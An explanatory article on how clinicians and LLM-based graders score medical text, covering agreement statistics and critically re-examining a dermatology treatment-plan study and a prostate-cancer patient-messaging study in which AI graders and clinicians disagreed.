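# When Clinicians and AI Systems Grade the Same Medical Text Differently

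## How people and AI systems grade clinical text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft medical text such as treatment plans, replies to patients' messages, summaries of hospital stays, and answers to medical questions. Before a hospital relies on this text, someone has to judge how good it is. Clinicians have traditionally done this, but increasingly a second language model does it instead. The two can disagree sharply, as when specialists and an AI grader reached opposite verdicts on a set of dermatology treatment plans.

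An AI grader is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares texts. Research papers usually call it an "LLM judge" and the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". A clinician grader is a doctor, nurse or other health professional who scores or compares the same texts.

### What there is to grade

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used AI graders. Most concerned decision support (diagnoses, treatment recommendations), clinical documentation, medical question answering, or communication with patients.

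Very little of this material has a single right answer. Two competent doctors planning treatment for the same patient with heart failure may start different drugs and schedule follow-up at different intervals. A summary has to leave out most of the record, and what it can safely leave out depends on who will read it. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, found no consensus even on which qualities of a clinical answer a grader should assess. After reviewing earlier rubrics, they settled on correctness, relevance to the question, and whether the answer tells the patient about risks.

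Older automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE avoid the problem by counting the words that a text shares with a reference answer. This works badly in medicine, since "signs of pneumonia" and "no signs of pneumonia" share nearly all their words. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* that these scores track factual accuracy only weakly. *Artificial Authority*, a 2026 review by Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, describes two systems for writing clinical notes that earned almost the same overlap scores. People who read 40 of the notes, however, found that one system contradicted itself about the patient's age, gender or body parts far more often than the other.

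### Why developers and hospitals turned to AI graders

That leaves human readers, who are slow and expensive. In one study that Genovese and colleagues describe, physicians needed about ten minutes to grade a summary of a patient's record, while an AI grader needed 22 seconds. In another, clinicians spent 1,618 hours, or roughly forty working weeks for one person, checking 13,290 statements from hospital summaries against the patients' records. A developer who changes the system every month would have to repeat this work each time. Li and colleagues argue that medical AI needs continuous monitoring after deployment rather than a single test at the start, so hospitals would face a similar difficulty.

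The practice of using AI models as graders came from outside medicine. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a strong model could stand in for people in judging which chatbot answers they prefer on open-ended questions. It compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with 3,000 expert votes and 3,000 votes from the public. GPT-4 agreed with the human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the voters agreed with one another. The paper gave the method its name and much of its credibility. However, its 80 test questions covered areas such as writing, role-play, mathematics and coding, with no category for medicine, and it documented AI graders that favoured whichever answer came first or was longer. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence about how well AI systems grade discharge summaries.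 *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, cautiously recommends keeping physicians as the primary reference and checking an AI grader against them separately on every criterion.

### Three grading formats, one discharge summary

In an invented case, a 74-year-old woman goes home after treatment for heart failure with a new prescription for 40 mg a day of furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid. A language model writes summary A, which is short and tidy but gives the dose as 80 mg. The ward doctor writes summary B, which is longer and rather untidy but gives the correct dose.

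In pointwise grading, the grader sees one text and scores it on a scale, one criterion at a time. In pairwise grading, the grader sees two texts and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. In pass-or-fail grading, the grader checks whether a text contains a defined fault. The same summary could correctly score 5 out of 5 for succinctness, be judged better organised than another summary, and fail when a careful grader with access to the chart checks it for medication errors.

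The formats also fail in different ways. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) point out that a bad pointwise grader over- or underrates quality, a bad pairwise grader misleads whoever is choosing between systems, and a bad pass-or-fail grader either lets harmful text through or raises false alarms. Pairwise grading also takes many more comparisons as systems are added, from 45 per question for ten systems to 190 for twenty. Pointwise grading avoids this growth, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss small differences and that absolute scores are likely to drift when the grading model changes.

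### Rubrics, blinding and the reference

A rubric is the written criteria and scale that a grader must apply. The PDSQI-9, a well-known clinical example, lists nine qualities of a good record summary, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. People read the rubric in training or on screen, while an AI grader receives it in its prompt. Pakull and colleagues gave their AI graders the criteria in the same wording the clinicians had seen, and in a second condition added the codebook used to train those clinicians.

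A rubric also has to specify whether graders score an answer as a whole or sentence by sentence. Bologna and colleagues had physicians grade some answers each way. Grading by sentence took about 460 seconds per answer, compared with about 240 for grading the whole answer. It raised agreement on correctness from 0.74 to about 0.9 but lowered agreement on relevance from 0.71 to about 0.3, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A sentence can be false on its own, but its relevance depends on the rest of the answer. To turn sentence scores into a grade for the whole answer, the researchers counted an answer as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, and as relevant if any sentence was relevant.

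Blinding means hiding from the grader who or what wrote the text. Chatbot Arena, the public voting site in the study by Zheng and colleagues, revealed the names of the two chatbots only after the vote. A blinded grader may still guess the author from the style. For this reason, the researchers behind the German discharge summaries used by Pakull and colleagues had instructed the model to match the doctors' style. Researchers who use AI graders also have to deal with position bias, a change of verdict when the same two texts appear in the other order. They can randomise the order, or run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same text wins both times.

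The reference is the judgement that a study treats as correct when it tests another grader, and researchers can choose it in several ways. Pakull and colleagues used the median of the clinicians' scores for pointwise grading and the majority vote for pairwise grading. For errors in letters to cancer patients, they counted a section as faulty if either of two oncologists had flagged a major or critical error, because they judged that a missed error does more harm than a needless flag. The choice of rule can decide the result. Suppose one oncologist flags four sections and the other flags five, with two in common. An AI grader that flags exactly those two has found every faulty section if the reference counts only sections that both oncologists flagged, but two of seven if it counts sections that either flagged.

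The comparison also depends on which clinician is used. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI graders accepted more answers as suitably uncertain than the stricter clinician did on the same 50 items. Only three of the four were clearly more lenient than the clinicians' consensus, and the difference was weaker still against the most lenient clinician. The paper also notes that a panel of AI graders can agree with one another and all be wrong, which agreement statistics easily obscure. Their agreement shows that their verdicts are reliable, meaning repeatable, but doesn't show that they are valid, meaning that they measure the right thing.

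### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of texts on which two graders give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but a loose definition of agreement can inflate it. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) counted a clinician and an AI grader as agreeing whenever their scores were within two points on a 10-point scale, and by that standard they agreed on the factuality of 23 out of 30 case reports. Two graders who picked whole numbers from 1 to 10 at random would meet that standard 44% of the time.

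Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a teaching example in which two obstetricians, A and C, sort 20 recordings of fetal heart rate into normal and abnormal. The arithmetic would be the same for a clinician and an AI system grading 20 summaries as pass or fail.

| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
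|---|---|---|---|
| A: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

The obstetricians agree on 6 + 11 = 17 recordings, or 0.85. Obstetrician A calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and C calls 45% abnormal. If both handed out labels at random at those rates, they would agree on "abnormal" with probability 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 and on "normal" with probability 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385, which makes 0.52 in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was available beyond chance:

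kappa = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. With only 20 recordings, the estimate's 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.38 to 1.00.

Kappa can be low when one verdict is rare, even if two graders usually agree. Suppose both graders pass 17 of 20 summaries, the first alone fails two others, and the second alone fails the remaining one. They agree on 85%, but chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86, so kappa is −0.07. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Gwet's coefficient (AC1 for categories, AC2 for ordered scales) estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to rare verdicts. In this example, AC1 is 0.83. Pakull and colleagues preferred Gwet's coefficient because some of the faults in their material, such as stigmatising language, rarely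 occurred.

The higher number is not necessarily the more accurate one. In the invented example, the two graders never failed the same summary, and agreement on failures is what matters for safety. Vanbelle and colleagues describe a separate measure for this, the proportion of positive agreement, which is 0.80 for the two obstetricians and zero for the graders in the example. Many papers also translate kappa into words such as "moderate" or "almost perfect". Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, consider those words inappropriate for Gwet's coefficient, although Pakull and colleagues apply them to it.

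For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the texts. Its consistency version ignores a constant gap between two graders, while its absolute-agreement version counts the gap as error. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value shows a systematic difference between the graders. If a paper reports "the ICC" without naming the version, readers can't tell whether it counts a constant gap as error.

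Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of graders, any type of scale and missing scores. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator–Krippendorff's Alpha Calculator*, give the customary thresholds, with 0.80 or more as satisfactory and anything below 0.67 as poor.

Kendall's tau compares only the order in which two graders rank items. It is the number of pairs of items that both graders put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided (when there are no ties) by the total number of pairs. The result runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly opposite ones. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) uses it to compare how specialists and AI graders rank competing products.

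### Random disagreement, level shift and reversal

Two graders can differ in ways that call for different responses. In the invented scores below, a clinician and three AI graders mark the same five summaries out of 10, and a summary needs 7 to pass.

| | Clinician | Random disagreement | Level shift | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Summary 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Summary 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
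| Summary 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Summary 5 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Average score | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Summaries that pass | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 |
| Kendall's tau with clinician | – | 0.6 | 1 | −1 |
| ICC, consistency | – | 0.80 | 1.00 | below 0 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | – | 0.83 | 0.56 | below 0 |

When disagreement is random, the first AI grader scores some texts a point too high and others a point too low, and the two ICC values are nearly equal. Averaging over more texts or more graders would remove most of the noise.

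In a level shift, one grader scores everything higher or lower than another but keeps the same order. The second AI grader scores every summary two points higher than the clinician does. Its scores correlate perfectly with the clinician's, but it passes summaries 2 and 3, which the clinician fails. Geijer and colleagues warn against using correlation as a measure of agreement for this reason. A developer who only wants to know which summary is best can ignore the shift, but a hospital with a fixed pass mark cannot. If the shift is constant, as it is here, subtracting two points restores the clinician's scores. Human graders show the same pattern. In the obstetric teaching example, a fifth obstetrician calls 12 of the 20 recordings abnormal, while the others call between 6 and 9 abnormal. Leaving out the fifth obstetrician raises the average agreement between pairs from 73% to 88%.

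In a reversal, two graders rank the same texts in opposite order. The third AI grader passes only the two summaries that the clinician thought worst. Its average score and number of passes are the same as the clinician's, so a study that published only averages and pass rates would report a perfect match. Subtracting or averaging scores doesn't correct a reversal, so someone has to find out what each grader rewards.

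A level shift that affects only one group of texts can also reverse the ranking between groups. Suppose a clinician gives three doctors' summaries 6, 7 and 8, and three machine-written ones 5, 6 and 7. An AI grader gives the doctors' summaries the same scores but adds two points to each machine-written one. The order within each group stays the same, but the doctors' summaries average one point higher on the clinician's scores and one point lower on the AI grader's. The correlation across all six summaries is still positive, at 0.45, so it doesn't reveal the reversal.

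## Dermatology treatment plans: specialists and an AI grader reach opposite verdicts

In *Divergent Realities*, a study from India by Sengupta and Panda (2025), ten dermatologists and two AI models wrote treatment plans for the same patients. The dermatologists scored their colleagues' plans higher than the AI-written ones, while an AI grader scored the AI-written plans higher. The AI grader ranked first a model that the dermatologists had ranked eleventh of twelve.

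### Sixty plans for five patients

Sengupta and Panda, both dermatologists in Kolkata, wrote five cases that have no single correct answer. One patient is a 52-year-old man with moderate to severe psoriasis and several cardiovascular conditions who is reluctant to have injections. Another is a 29-year-old woman with acne linked to polycystic ovary syndrome who wants to become pregnant soon, which rules out several standard acne drugs. A 34-year-old woman with severe eczema is a candidate for a biologic drug but was recently exposed to tuberculosis. A frail elderly woman has bullous pemphigoid (a blistering disease) that steroids have not controlled, and osteoporosis, which steroids can worsen. The last patient is a 40-year-old woman with dark skin and melasma (patches of excess pigment) who developed more dark marks after an earlier procedure.

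Ten board-certified dermatologists, with up to 15 years of practice since residency, each wrote a plan for every case, as did GPT-4o, the general-purpose model then behind ChatGPT, and o3, an OpenAI model built to reason in many steps. Sengupta and Panda asked the two models for the optimum strategy until the next visit, with the dose, route, frequency and duration of every drug, in two or three sentences and without a full explanation. They describe the dermatologists' task only as writing a practical, actionable strategy. If the dermatologists weren't asked for the same drug details, the models' plans may have been more complete on dosing from the start.

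GPT-4 then rewrote all 60 plans to even out their wording, length and format while keeping the clinical content, and the two researchers checked each result for lost information. The rewriting removed much of the phrasing that might help a grader recognise a chatbot, but kept differences of substance, such as a preference for newer drugs or closer monitoring.

For each case, each dermatologist scored the eleven plans that others had written, without knowing who wrote them. They gave each plan one overall score from 0 to 10, considering efficacy, safety, patient-centredness, feasibility and overall clinical appropriateness. This produced 550 scores, 45 for each dermatologist's plans and 50 for each model's. The AI grader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then scored each plan once, using the same scale and instructions. OpenAI made both models that wrote plans, so self-preference in the strict sense,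 where a grader favours its own model family, can't explain Gemini's verdict.

### The averages reverse, but the order does not

Sengupta and Panda report that the dermatologists gave human plans an average of 7.62 and AI plans 7.16, while Gemini gave human plans 6.79 and AI plans 7.75. They call the result a "near-perfect inversion of rankings". The table below lists all twelve plan authors and identifies the dermatologists by letter, in the order their colleagues ranked them.

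| Author | Dermatologists' score | Rank | Gemini's score | Rank | Difference in rank | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.17 | 1 | 6.20 | 11 | −10 | 100 |
| B | 7.84 | 2 | 6.86 | 8 | −6 | 36 |
| C | 7.81 | 3 | 7.00 | 6 | −3 | 9 |
| D | 7.71 | 4 | 7.12 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 7.43 | 5 | 6.84 | 9 | −4 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 7.38 | 6 | 7.30 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| F | 7.29 | 7 | 6.90 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 7.27 | 8 | 7.22 | 3 | 5 | 25 |
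| H | 7.25 | 9 | 6.64 | 10 | −1 | 1 |
| I | 7.20 | 10 | 7.16 | 4 | 6 | 36 |
| o3 | 6.97 | 11 | 8.20 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| J | 6.87 | 12 | 6.00 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | | 340 |

Spearman's rank correlation turns the last column into a single number that runs from 1 for identical orders, through 0 for unrelated ones, to −1 for a mirror image. For n authors, it is 1 minus six times the sum of the squared differences, divided by n(n² − 1):

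1 − (6 × 340) / (12 × 143) = 1 − 2040/1716 = −0.19

Completely reversing twelve ranks would give a sum of squared rank differences of 572, and two unrelated rankings would give about 286. The observed sum is 340, which is much closer to the figure for unrelated rankings.

Among the ten dermatologists alone, ranked afresh from 1 to 10, the squared differences add up to 172:

1 − (6 × 172) / (10 × 99) = 1 − 1032/990 = −0.04

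Gemini's ranking of the ten dermatologists was nearly unrelated to their ranking of one another, rather than the reverse of it. Of the 45 possible pairs of dermatologists, the two sets of scores put 21 in the same order and 24 in opposite orders, about what chance would produce. Both put the same dermatologist last. Sengupta and Panda write in their discussion that the human experts ranked o3 last, but their table puts it eleventh, just above that dermatologist.

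These correlations are imprecise. With ten authors, a rank correlation must be above about 0.65 or below about -0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Many of the ranks also depend on tiny differences. The scores that dermatologists F, G, H and I received from their colleagues differ by less than a tenth of a point. The data could fit either moderate agreement or moderate disagreement between Gemini and the dermatologists about human plans, but they do not support the claim of a near-perfect inversion.

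Most of the reversal comes from o3. Compared with the dermatologists' scores, Gemini's were about 0.7 points lower for the human plans, almost the same for GPT-4o's, and 1.2 points higher for o3's. The dermatologists had ranked GPT-4o above five of the ten humans and below the other five. Without o3, the rank correlation over the remaining eleven authors is −0.05, and the study would have reported only a mild disagreement about GPT-4o.

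Even in Gemini's grading, GPT-4o took second place by only 0.08 points on average over the best-placed dermatologist, or 0.4 points in total over five plans. If Gemini had scored one of GPT-4o's plans half a point lower, a dermatologist would have come second.

### Statistics from five cases

Both comparisons have a p-value of 0.0313, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference. Two very different sets of scores would rarely give the same p-value by coincidence, so the match is probably due to the small number of cases.

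Sengupta and Panda used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks paired differences by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones dominate. Suppose each case supplies one pair, the average score of its human plans and the average score of its AI plans. If the type of author made no difference, all 2⁵ = 32 patterns of plus and minus signs across the five differences would be equally likely. Only one pattern has all five pointing in the predicted direction, so the smallest p-value a one-sided test on five cases can give is 1/32, which rounds to 0.0313. A two-sided test also counts the pattern in which all five point the other way, so its minimum is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

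Sengupta and Panda specify neither the pairs nor whether the test was one-sided, so this reading is an inference from the number. If it is right, the dermatologists' average scores favoured human plans in all five cases and Gemini's favoured AI plans in all five. A one-sided test is fair only when researchers choose its direction beforehand, and these two tests run in opposite directions. With two-sided tests, neither difference would be significant, even though five cases can't give a more consistent result. A sixth case that agreed with the others would have lowered the two-sided p-value to 0.031.

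Sengupta and Panda also fitted a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for strict and lenient graders and for differences between cases. It confirmed that the dermatologists scored o3's plans lower than human ones (p = 0.012). The researchers report no such finding for GPT-4o.

Two other reported means don't match the table. The ten dermatologists' averages in the table have a mean of 7.48, not the reported 7.62, and the two models' averages have a mean of 7.18, not 7.16. Each dermatologist's plans received 45 scores, so unequal numbers of scores can't explain the difference in the dermatologists' mean. Using the table's figures reduces the dermatologists' lead from 0.46 points to 0.31. Gemini's reported averages match its table.

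The dermatologists' agreement with one another had an intraclass correlation of 0.561, which Sengupta and Panda call moderate. They don't say whether this describes a single grader or the average of the whole group, and the two can differ widely. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), three clinicians rated how actionable each piece of diabetes advice was, and the reliability of those ratings was 0.324 for one clinician and 0.590 for the average of three. If 0.561 describes a single dermatologist, the average of ten would have a reliability of about 0.93, and the group's verdict on each plan would be solid. If it already describes the average of ten, a single dermatologist's reliability would be only about 0.11, and the "human verdict" would be an average of ten rather different opinions.

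### The explanation from experience

Sengupta and Panda attribute the reversal to the graders' different sources of knowledge. Dermatologists learn from treating patients, within the limits of local custom and the drugs available, so a colleague's plan based on similar experience looks right to them. An AI model learns from a vast body of text, including the international literature, and may recommend a treatment that has good trial data but that few doctors in India use. On this account, o3 wrote the most advanced plans, the dermatologists took them to be impractical or mistaken, and Gemini recognised the evidence behind them. The researchers suggest that o3's low score reflects a "knowledge gap" and may not be a failure of the model.

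They attribute the dermatologists' part in this to cognitive biases, including confirmation bias and status quo bias, the tendency to stay with existing practice. They add that the graders were told to assume no constraints but may have fallen back on their habits anyway. But feasibility was one of the rubric's five criteria, and a dermatologist who takes points off for a drug that patients in Kolkata can't get is applying it. That criterion conflicts with the instruction to assume no constraints, so a low score based on feasibility is poor evidence of bias.

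The account also rests on a guess about what o3 wrote. Sengupta and Panda say that its plans potentially involved new drugs or unconventional strategies, but they don't quote any of the plans or count how many contained either. The dermatologists weren't given reasons for any unusual choice, because the prompt told the models to keep explanation to a minimum. Sengupta and Panda conclude that AI systems should explain their recommendations to doctors, but their study did not compare plans with and without an explanation.

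### Do clinicians favour familiar treatment?

Research outside dermatology gives the explanation some support. *Status Quo Bias*, an article about surgery, says that established practice persists because surgeons feel the risks of a change more keenly than its benefits, new techniques take time to learn, and routine saves effort under pressure. It adds that rules of thumb drawn from experience generally suit the conditions in which people use them, so familiarity can be a sensible guide to what will work in a particular clinic. In the interviews for *Patient and clinician perspectives on clinical trials in transplant failure*, one clinician called current practice "clinical inertia", and a transplant surgeon discussing whether to remove a failed kidney said "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". These remarks show that clinicians recognise the tendency in themselves, but not how much it affects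 their judgement of someone else's plan.

A later study did not replicate the best-known experiment on how additional options affect physicians' decisions. In the original experiment, Redelmeier and Shafir asked physicians about a patient with hip osteoarthritis who was due for referral to a surgeon. When the physicians could add one other drug, 47% did so, but when they could choose between two drugs, only 28% chose either. Having more options seemed to make them more likely to keep the existing plan. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, updated this scenario, added one about opioids for back pain, and randomly assigned 402 American physicians to see one alternative or several. The physicians departed from the existing plan in 44% of decisions when they saw one alternative and in 62% when they saw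 two or more.

This trial removes one popular argument for status quo bias among doctors, but it only partly bears on the dermatology study. Altinger and colleagues tested whether extra options make physicians stick with a current plan. All the alternatives were anti-inflammatory painkillers, which any primary care physician knows, so the physicians never had to judge a treatment they had not used, whereas the dermatologists supposedly did with o3.

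Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology*, asked nine ophthalmologists to compare how AMIE, a medical AI system built on Gemini, and human specialists answered 100 invented cases. The graders did not know which answers came from the AI. Consultants, who averaged almost 15 years' experience, preferred the AI answer in 36% of comparisons. Fellows, with about eight years, preferred it in 55%, and residents, with about four, in 67%.

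One would expect this pattern if clinicians become more set in their habits with experience, but the ophthalmologists' later comments suggest another reason. Some found the AI system's lists of tests and treatments too long and wanted a focused account of the most likely diagnosis. Sevgi and colleagues also think that consultants preferred the human answers for their focus. The graders also asked for drug names and availability to match their own country, which is a practical request rather than a prejudice. There were only three consultants, so one person's taste could change the result considerably.

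Graders' verdicts also depend on how the question is put. Using a rubric, the same ophthalmologists rated the AI system's treatment suggestions as appropriate and comprehensive in 82% of cases, compared with 54% for the human answers. Their overall preference was almost even, at 53% to 47%. With the rubric, they gave credit for completeness, but when choosing freely between two answers they could also penalise excess. Graders who give a single overall score, as in the dermatology study, must each decide how to weigh completeness against excess.

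Some rating scales treat familiarity as part of quality. In *Large language models for breast cancer treatment planning*, three senior oncologists scored plans from 1 to 5, and the top mark meant "fully consistent with clinical judgment", so a sound but unusual plan would probably not receive it.

However, the nine blinded ophthalmologists in the study by Sevgi and colleagues, as a group, scored the AI answers above the human ones on all five rubric items. Whatever led the Indian dermatologists to mark o3 down is therefore not a fixed part of how doctors judge machine-written plans.

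### Other explanations that fit the same scores

Sengupta and Panda's experiment can't distinguish their explanation of the dermatology scores from three others. o3's plans may have contained mistakes that the specialists noticed and Gemini missed. Gemini may have favored elaborate plans, with more drugs and more monitoring, whether or not any evidence supported them. AI models trained on similar text may also share preferences and blind spots. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) cites research in which AI graders tended to prefer text that was more predictable to them.

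The opposite verdicts are hard to interpret partly because Gemini was the only AI grader. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) had three leading models grade the same answers with the same rubric, and they disagreed with one another as well as with physicians. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini gave an average score of 74%, matching the physicians, while GPT-5 gave 59%. Another AI grader might have rated o3 very differently. Gemini also scored each plan only once, so there is no way to tell how much its scores would vary between runs.

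The dermatologists considered feasibility, efficacy and safety but recorded only one number, without reasons. Separate scores could have helped show why o3 lost points. Losses mainly on feasibility, but not efficacy, would have suggested that local availability was the problem, while losses on safety would have suggested that its plans were dangerous.

No one checked the plans against an outside standard either. The patients were invented, so there were no outcomes to follow, but the plans for at least some cases could have been compared with treatment guidelines. Practical Dermatology's *ChatGPT and DeepSeek Largely Align With Psoriasis Treatment Guidelines* (2026), for example, reports 87.1% agreement between each chatbot and American psoriasis guidelines. Without such a check, the description of o3's plans as optimal rests on Gemini's approval, which is the judgement in dispute.

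Sengupta and Panda promised to release the cases, the original and rewritten plans, and all 610 individual scores with the final published version. Neither that version nor a direct replication seems to have appeared.

### How to test the explanation

The unreleased data would allow a simple first test of whether familiarity drives the scores. Every dermatologist wrote a plan for each case before grading the others, so the researchers could count how many drugs each graded plan shares with the grader's own. If familiarity drives the scores, plans that resemble the grader's own should score higher, whether a colleague or an AI model wrote them. The researchers could also check whether dermatologists just out of residency gave o3's plans higher scores than those with 15 years in practice did, as the eye study would predict.

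A proper test would separate familiarity from evidence. The original study may have confounded the two, since o3's plans were supposedly both unfamiliar and well supported. Researchers could write four plans for each patient. For the man with psoriasis, two plans would use treatments that guidelines support equally well, one that local dermatologists prescribe every week and one that few of them have tried. The other two would use weakly supported treatments, one common and one uncommon. Before any grading began, a separate group of dermatologists would confirm which treatments are familiar, and specialists consulting the guidelines would rate the evidence. All the plans would have the same length and level of detail, so that graders could not mistake elaborateness for quality.

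The graders should include dermatologists in India, dermatologists in a country where the newer drugs are routine, and several AI models from different companies, each scoring every plan more than once. They would score efficacy, safety and feasibility separately and give a short reason for each score. Half of the graders would learn which drugs the patient can obtain and afford, and the other half would have firm instructions to treat every drug as available. Half of the plans would include a brief justification. The study would need dozens of cases, because adding graders can't make up for the statistical limits of having too few cases.

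*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) describes a useful safeguard for AI grading. An AI grader, whose source material included published guidelines, scored three plans for each of 20 fictional rheumatology patients, two by AI models and one by a specialist board. The board's plan served as a check on the grader, since a competent grader should score a good expert plan highly. In the dermatology experiment, an AI grader that marked down familiar, well-supported plans would fail the same check.

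If Sengupta and Panda are right, Indian dermatologists will mark down unfamiliar plans even when the evidence is strong, but dermatologists who use those drugs every week won't. A short justification should narrow the gap. The AI graders will reward strong evidence whether or not a treatment is common in India. If they also give high marks to uncommon treatments with weak support, they are rewarding novelty. If the dermatologists mark down only the weakly supported plans, unfamiliarity isn't lowering their scores, and errors in o3's original plans more likely explain its low score. If the penalty for unfamiliar plans appears only under feasibility, and only among graders who know that the drug is hard to get, the dermatologists were judging correctly for their own patients.

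## Replies to cancer patients: clinicians prefer the care team, AI graders prefer the bot

*Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split to the dermatology experiment, but with messages from real patients instead of invented ones. Clinicians at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, slightly preferred its staff's replies to men with prostate cancer, while AI graders preferred a chatbot's replies to the same messages. The researchers, mostly from Mayo and MIT, posted their preprint in June 2026 but did the grading in 2024.

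### Two replies to each message

Hao and colleagues took 157 requests for medical advice (158 in some of their tables) that 90 patients had sent through the hospital's online portal. The care team had answered each request once. A bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 then answered the same requests, with access to each patient's diagnosis, radiation treatment and clinical notes. Its prompt, printed in the study's *Supplementary Information*, included instructions to write as the attending physician, to favour over-the-counter drugs where appropriate, and not to tell patients to contact their provider.

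Three clinicians scored every reply from 1 to 5 on completeness, correctness, clarity and empathy, for a total out of 20, without knowing who had written it. Four AI models then applied the same rubric, with access to the patient records but no worked examples.

| Grader | Bot | Care team | Bot's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (average of three) | 18.19 | 18.52 | −0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 17.70 | 15.83 | 1.87 |
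| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.05 | 13.14 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.50 | 13.57 | 1.93 |
| GPT-4, as printed | 17.70 | 19.45 | −1.75 |

The clinicians scored the care team's replies only slightly higher than the bot's. Most of the team's lead came from correctness, where it scored 4.59 and the bot 4.29. The team also led by 0.11 on completeness and 0.04 on clarity, while the bot led by 0.12 on empathy. In *Retrospective Comparative Analysis of Prostate Cancer In-Basket Messages*, an earlier article on the same grading, Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2025) called the two sets of replies comparable on everything but empathy. But the clinicians would have sent fewer of the bot's replies unedited and would have rewritten or rejected more of them.

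All the AI graders except GPT-4 gave lower totals than the clinicians did, but the gap differed between the bot and the care team. Gemini's total was about three points lower for the bot and more than five points lower for the care team. Correctness was an exception. The clinicians gave the bot its lowest mark for correctness, while GPT-4o gave it its highest, 4.89. This difference matters because overrating correctness is more dangerous to patients than underrating empathy.

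### GPT-4's contradictory scores

Hao and colleagues write that all four AI graders preferred the bot on all four criteria. But the caption to their figure gives GPT-4's average scores as 17.7 for the bot and 19.45 for the care team, and a table in the supplement also shows the care team scoring higher.

The standard deviations in that table suggest that the caption and the table are wrong. The table gives GPT-4's empathy scores for the care team an average of 4.84 on a scale of 0 to 5, with a standard deviation of 1.23. With that average, the standard deviation can't exceed √((5 − 4.84) × 4.84) = 0.88. The standard deviation for correctness is also impossible. The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the two rows of averages but left the standard deviations in place. Every number would then be possible, and GPT-4 would have preferred the bot by 1.75 points, but only the individual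 scores could confirm this. The finding is secure for three AI graders.

### How the AI graders could be consistent and still disagree

The AI graders' averaged intraclass correlation ranged from 0.67 to 0.82 across criteria, but their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.07 to 0.18. The two statistics can differ this much without any bias towards the bot, though Hao and colleagues take the gap as a sign of systematic bias rather than genuine agreement.

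They used the consistency version of the intraclass correlation, which ignores constant gaps between graders, and calculated it for the average of four graders. By the standard formula, 0.82 for an average of four corresponds to about 0.53 for a single grader, and 0.67 corresponds to about 0.34. Alpha describes individual scores and counts constant gaps as disagreement. Suppose a harsh grader gives three replies 1, 2 and 3, and a lenient one gives them 3, 4 and 5. Their consistency is perfect, but their scores for each reply differ by 2, which gives a squared difference of 4. The average squared difference across all pairs of the six scores is also 4, so alpha is 1 − 4/4 = 0. The real AI graders had similar gaps, with GPT-4o giving the bot 4.11 for empathy and Llama giving it 3.03.

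Neither statistic compares the bot with the care team. A shared preference for the bot would raise the intraclass correlation a little, because the graders would agree that one half of the replies was better. But the bot led by only about half a point, which is small compared with the spread of scores within each half. If the graders had agreed on nothing else, the averaged correlation would be below 0.3 rather than 0.82, so they must also have agreed to some extent on which of the bot's replies, or which of the team's, were better. The evidence for a shared preference is in the totals, where models from three companies each put the bot almost two points ahead, though the totals can't show whether that preference is a mistake.

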